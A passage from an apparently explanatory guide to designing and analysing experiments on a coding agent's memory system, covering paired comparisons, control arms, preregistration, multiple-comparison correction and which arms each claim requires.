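The developer can also test whether the benefit is limited to tasks that the notes should help with. Suppose the agent attempts 200 spreadsheet tasks using the same bank of coding notes, which contains nothing relevant to them. After a retry, it solves 96 with the memory system's usual selection and 92 with mismatched notes, a gain of 2 percentage points. It solves 18 tasks only with the usual selection and 14 only with mismatched notes, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

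The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

(62% − 50%) − (48% − 46%) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

The two sets of tasks are separate, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 2.8²), or 4.3 points. The 95% interval is 10 ± 8.4 points, which excludes zero. This supports the claim that the notes help mainly on related tasks, if both sets leave similar room for improvement.

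Testing each gain separately and comparing whether each is significant would be a mistake. Suppose the discordant pairs on the spreadsheet tasks had split 21 to 11, for a gain of 5 points. That gain would not be significant, while the 12-point gain on coding tasks would be. But the difference between them would be 7 ± 8.4 points, which is compatible with no difference.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found it in 111 of 200 articles. In those 111, researchers tested an effect separately in females and males, then treated a significant result in only one sex as evidence of a sex difference.

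### The same headline with two other verdicts

The developer's original report gave only two numbers, 80 and 124. These alternative results have the same two numbers but support different conclusions:

| | Original example | Claim refuted | Claim undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory-free retry | 104 | 122 | 114 |
| Recall disabled | 104 | 123 | 114 |
| Mismatched memory | 100 | 124 | 116 |
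| Relevant memory | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| Discordant pairs, relevant to mismatched | 34 to 10 | 9 to 9 | 26 to 18 |
| Benefit of relevant content (90% interval) | +12 (+6.7 to +17.3) | 0 (−3.5 to +3.5) | +4 (−1.4 to +9.4) |

In the refuted case, a plain retry produces 21 of the 22 points. The interval for the effect of relevant content lies inside the 5-point margin, so the data rule out a worthwhile benefit from that content. The developer still needs a positive control, such as planted notes with the correct fix, to show that recall was working.

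The tie at 124 would not be enough by itself, because if the discordant pairs had split 22 to 22 instead of 9 to 9, the 90% interval would be 0 ± 5.5, which extends just past the margin.

In the undecided case, relevant memory solves eight more tasks than mismatched memory, but p is about 0.29. The true effect could be zero or well above the 5 points that would justify using the memory. If the true effect is 4 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,080 tasks. The developer can collect more data or report that the experiment was inconclusive.

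### What to fix before the first run

These verdicts are only trustworthy if the developer doesn't choose the rules after seeing the scores. Preregistration means recording the rules, with a date, before the experiment starts. For this example, the record should include:

- the main comparison (relevant against mismatched memory) and the version of the test;
- the 5-point margin and the reason for it;
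- the number of tasks and runs, and when to stop;
- how to score crashes, timeouts and missing answers;
- the results that would count against the claim.

Verma registered hypotheses, decision rules and falsification criteria before each experiment, and the results went against both hypotheses about feedback. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, builds one of its rules into the analysis program, which gives any group with fewer than 25 pairs an interval and the label "insufficient sample", but no test.

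The record should also state how many comparisons the developer plans to test and how to correct for that number. Verma used Holm's correction, which starts with the smallest p-value. With three comparisons, that value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. *NeutronGym* makes more than a dozen comparisons without a correction, so it treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmatory.

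The order of the arms should be random because companies sometimes update a model without notice, and an outage can affect whichever arm is running, as it did in the memory experiments by Son and colleagues. For each failed task, the program can shuffle the four arms before running them, giving each its own memory and a clean workspace. Within a run, the tasks should come in the same sequence for every arm, and each run should use a new sequence.

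The arms must also receive the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a planned experiment in which one arm worked on a modified copy of the code while the other had the original. This made the pairing invalid, even though the task labels matched.

### Which arms each claim needs

Each run of the coding experiment takes 200 first attempts, then 120 retries in each of four arms, for a total of 680 attempts. An experiment that tests a narrower claim needs fewer arms.

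| Claim | Smallest set of arms | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A second attempt with memory beats a single attempt | First attempt, relevant memory | Relevant memory solves more tasks, whatever the cause |
| Memory beats a plain retry | Memory-free retry, relevant memory | Relevant memory solves more tasks |
| The agent benefits from the content of its notes | Memory-free retry, mismatched memory, relevant memory | Relevant memory beats both controls |
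| Reading the notes helps, beyond writing them | Recall disabled, relevant memory | Relevant memory solves more tasks |
| The benefit is specific to related tasks | Mismatched and relevant memory, on related and unrelated tasks | The gain is larger on related tasks |
| Memory has no worthwhile effect compared with a plain retry | Memory-free retry, relevant memory, planted correct notes | The interval lies inside the margin, and the planted notes raise the score |

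When money is short, the recall-disabled arm is usually the first to drop, which saves 120 attempts per run. If a separate model call writes each note after the attempt has ended, writing the note can't affect that attempt. The unrelated tasks can go next if the developer doesn't claim that the benefit is specific to related tasks.

Dropping the mismatched-memory control narrows the claim to "memory beats a plain retry", which may be all a buyer needs to know. The memory-free retry should be the last control dropped. The planted-note check is small enough to keep, because such a strong signal should show up on about 20 tasks.

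Cutting arms is usually better than cutting runs. Five runs with only the plain retry and relevant memory take 2,200 attempts and have a reasonable chance of settling one claim. Three runs with all four arms take 2,040 attempts and may not settle any claims.
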